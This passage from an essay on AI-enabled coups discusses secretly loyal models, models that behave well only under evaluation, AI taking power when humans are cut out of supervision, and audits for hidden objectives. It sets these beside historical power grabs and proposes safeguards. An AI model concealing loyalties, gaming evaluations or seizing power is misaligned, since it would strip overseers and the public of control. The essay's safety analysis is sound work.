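If AI reduces the number of officers who must cooperate to three, the chance that all of them do rises to 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. Real officers don't decide independently, since each watches what the others do. But copies of one AI model are far more alike than officers are. If one copy would help, the others probably would too, so one decision about how to train the model could replace thousands of officers' separate decisions about whether to help.

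Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a few people could gain this kind of control. Leaders could openly order AI systems built to be loyal to them and not to the law or the institution. Someone could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, so that it behaved normally until it had a chance to help them. Or a small group could keep the strongest AI capabilities to itself.

Whether AI could replace soldiers is the least certain part of the argument, because replacing them would require a great deal of reliable military hardware as well as capable software. A plot against a company's board would need no soldiers, and if AI could do the staff's work, a walkout like the one OpenAI's employees threatened in 2023 would not stop the plot.

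Plotters would also have to trust their AI. A comment on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters who cut people out could not easily use people to supervise the AI, so a model with goals of its own could more easily take power for itself. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but reckless ones would endanger everybody, including themselves.

### Weakening the four channels without force

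After 1992, Fujimori's government needed less military force to weaken its overseers, because it could achieve much of the same effect through bribery and changes in the law. Companies have also weakened their overseers, often lawfully.

An institution can hide what it does from its regulators. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI developer could do something similar with a model that behaves well only under evaluation. Deception on this scale is fraud, but a government may lawfully classify technical details if legislators can still inspect the programme.

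Money can weaken elections as well. The AI industry's spending on the 2026 midterms was mostly lawful and public, whereas Vladimiro Montesinos, Fujimori's intelligence chief, secretly bribed judges, opposition politicians and the owners of television stations. In *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), the economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found that he paid station owners about a hundred times as much as judges or politicians, and concluded that the news media had been the strongest check on the government. In September 2000 a small cable channel that he had not bribed broadcast a video of him paying a congressman to change sides, and Fujimori lost the presidency within ten weeks.

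A controlling shareholder can change the voting rules before any dispute arises. In 2012 Google's founders used their own votes to approve a new class of non-voting shares, which let the company pay staff and buy other firms with stock without reducing the founders' control. Some shareholders sued, and Google settled in 2013. The change was lawful, but it left outside shareholders with less chance of ever outvoting the founders.

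A company can weaken market exit as a check by making it expensive to leave or by making former staff afraid to speak. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that, under OpenAI's exit documents, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares and released former staff from the promise. Governments have harsher means, such as criminal charges. According to Human Rights Watch, Peru charged the lawyer Carlos Chipoco with "apology for terrorism" in 1992 on the basis of an intelligence report about his human rights work. The report mentioned his work for the organisation and two cases against Peru that he had taken to an international court.

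**Treaty oversight.** North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty entirely. In July 1999 Peru tried to withdraw only from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, while remaining in the human rights convention behind it. The court was hearing a case from Baruch Ivcher, a television owner. The government had stripped him of his citizenship, and with it his station, after critical broadcasts. The court ruled that Peru could not withdraw this way, but Peru ignored the ruling until Fujimori had left office.

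| Method | Lawful influence | Abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding information | Keeping technical details secret under rules that overseers can review | Deceiving inspectors, or hiding a whole programme from them |
| Spending on elections | Disclosed donations and advertising | Secret payments to officials or broadcasters |
| Changing charters or share rights | Amendment by the agreed procedure, with full disclosure | Misleading those who vote, or ignoring the procedure |
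| Retaliation | Enforcing reasonable confidentiality duties | Punishing someone for informing an overseer |
| Leaving a treaty | Giving the notice that the treaty requires | Leaving without notice to escape a pending ruling |

AI could make several of these methods easier, for example by searching staff messages for dissent or producing more documents than a committee could read. Courts can deal with the abuses as long as they remain independent. Lawful influence is harder to limit, because a holder can weaken its overseers gradually without breaking any rules.

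### Reasons to doubt that it would work

Every holder has rivals, which is the most reassuring fact. A company that tried to seize power would face competitors with models nearly as good and a government with an army. But competition between companies gives less protection against a president, because American developers all operate under the same government. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 showed how much pressure a government can put on a developer that refuses its terms.

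Control of computing power is also divided. Anthropic rents capacity from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, and each could cut it off. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose spreading power over AI more deliberately, with checks and balances among the public, the state, companies and the AI systems themselves. They acknowledge that their plan assumes a government that can distribute power, so it would help a working democracy more than a country in Peru's position after April 1992.

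Officials may refuse even a president's orders. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff barricaded the doors, some legislators climbed the fence, and within three hours all 190 members present, out of 300, had voted to end martial law. The constitutional court, which removed Yoon the following April, credited this outcome to the public's resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines would have carried out the orders fully unless somebody had trained them not to. But no army could replace most of its soldiers with machines overnight, so legislators would have time to object during the transition.

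Critics also doubt that any holder could get far enough ahead. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, so a model with a three-month lead could handle tasks only about 1.7 times as long as its rivals could, which is far from decisive. Davidson, who has also worked on how quickly AI could take off (AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025), thinks AI may speed up AI research. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would contain as much progress as 30 months do now, and the leading model could handle tasks about 180 times as long (2^7.5). Time horizons are a poor measure of power, though, and nobody knows whether such a speed-up will happen. The leader would also have only about three months to turn its advantage into control before its rivals caught up, and factories and weapons take longer than that to build.

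Many specialists still take the danger seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and the experts ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe AI risks. On average they gave it more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even with practical precautions. The survey defined catastrophe broadly, from $100 billion of losses to the global collapse of democracy, and Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs and do not predict frequencies.

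### Safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers and governments to agree on rules against using AI to seize power, and to build those rules into the systems. The simplest safeguard is to require several people's consent before anyone uses the most capable models for critical purposes, such as military operations inside the country. For example, if approval required three of five keyholders, a plotter would need to win over three people. The keyholders would have to come from different institutions, and whoever controls the AI must not be able to dismiss them. Fujimori could ignore Peru's judges because he could dismiss them by decree.

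Sharing access to advanced AI among the branches of government would stop the executive from having much better models than the bodies that check it. Senate staff took years to review six million pages on the CIA's prisons, and a capable model could have shortened that work considerably. But wider access gives thieves more places to steal a model from. Legislators and courts need a model that can read documents and find inconsistencies, but they may not need its most dangerous skills, such as hacking.

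If every branch used the same model, one hidden loyalty could compromise them all, so independent auditors would have to look for one first. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. This is encouraging for auditors with full access, but a skilled insider who knew their methods would probably hide a loyalty better.

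Developers could also train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. A refusal rule would work best against obvious requests and less well against a plan split into harmless-looking tasks. Whoever trains the model can remove the rule, which is another reason to require several people's consent before a major change.

Safeguards such as outside audits and keys held by several people have to be in place before anyone has a decisive AI capability, because a ruler who has already replaced reluctant soldiers with obedient machines has no reason to accept them. The safeguards also need people able to enforce them, as Peru's legislators found when the army ignored their vote to remove Fujimori. A Peruvian court convicted Fujimori of crimes that included kidnapping a journalist on the night of the coup, but only in 2009, seventeen years after the coup and more than eight years after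 he lost power.

Rules are easier to agree on while nobody knows whom they will bind. The next American president takes office in January 2029, and neither party can be sure of winning. Democrats and Republicans both have reason to limit what a president from the other party could do with AI, but the winning party will have less reason to do so after the election.
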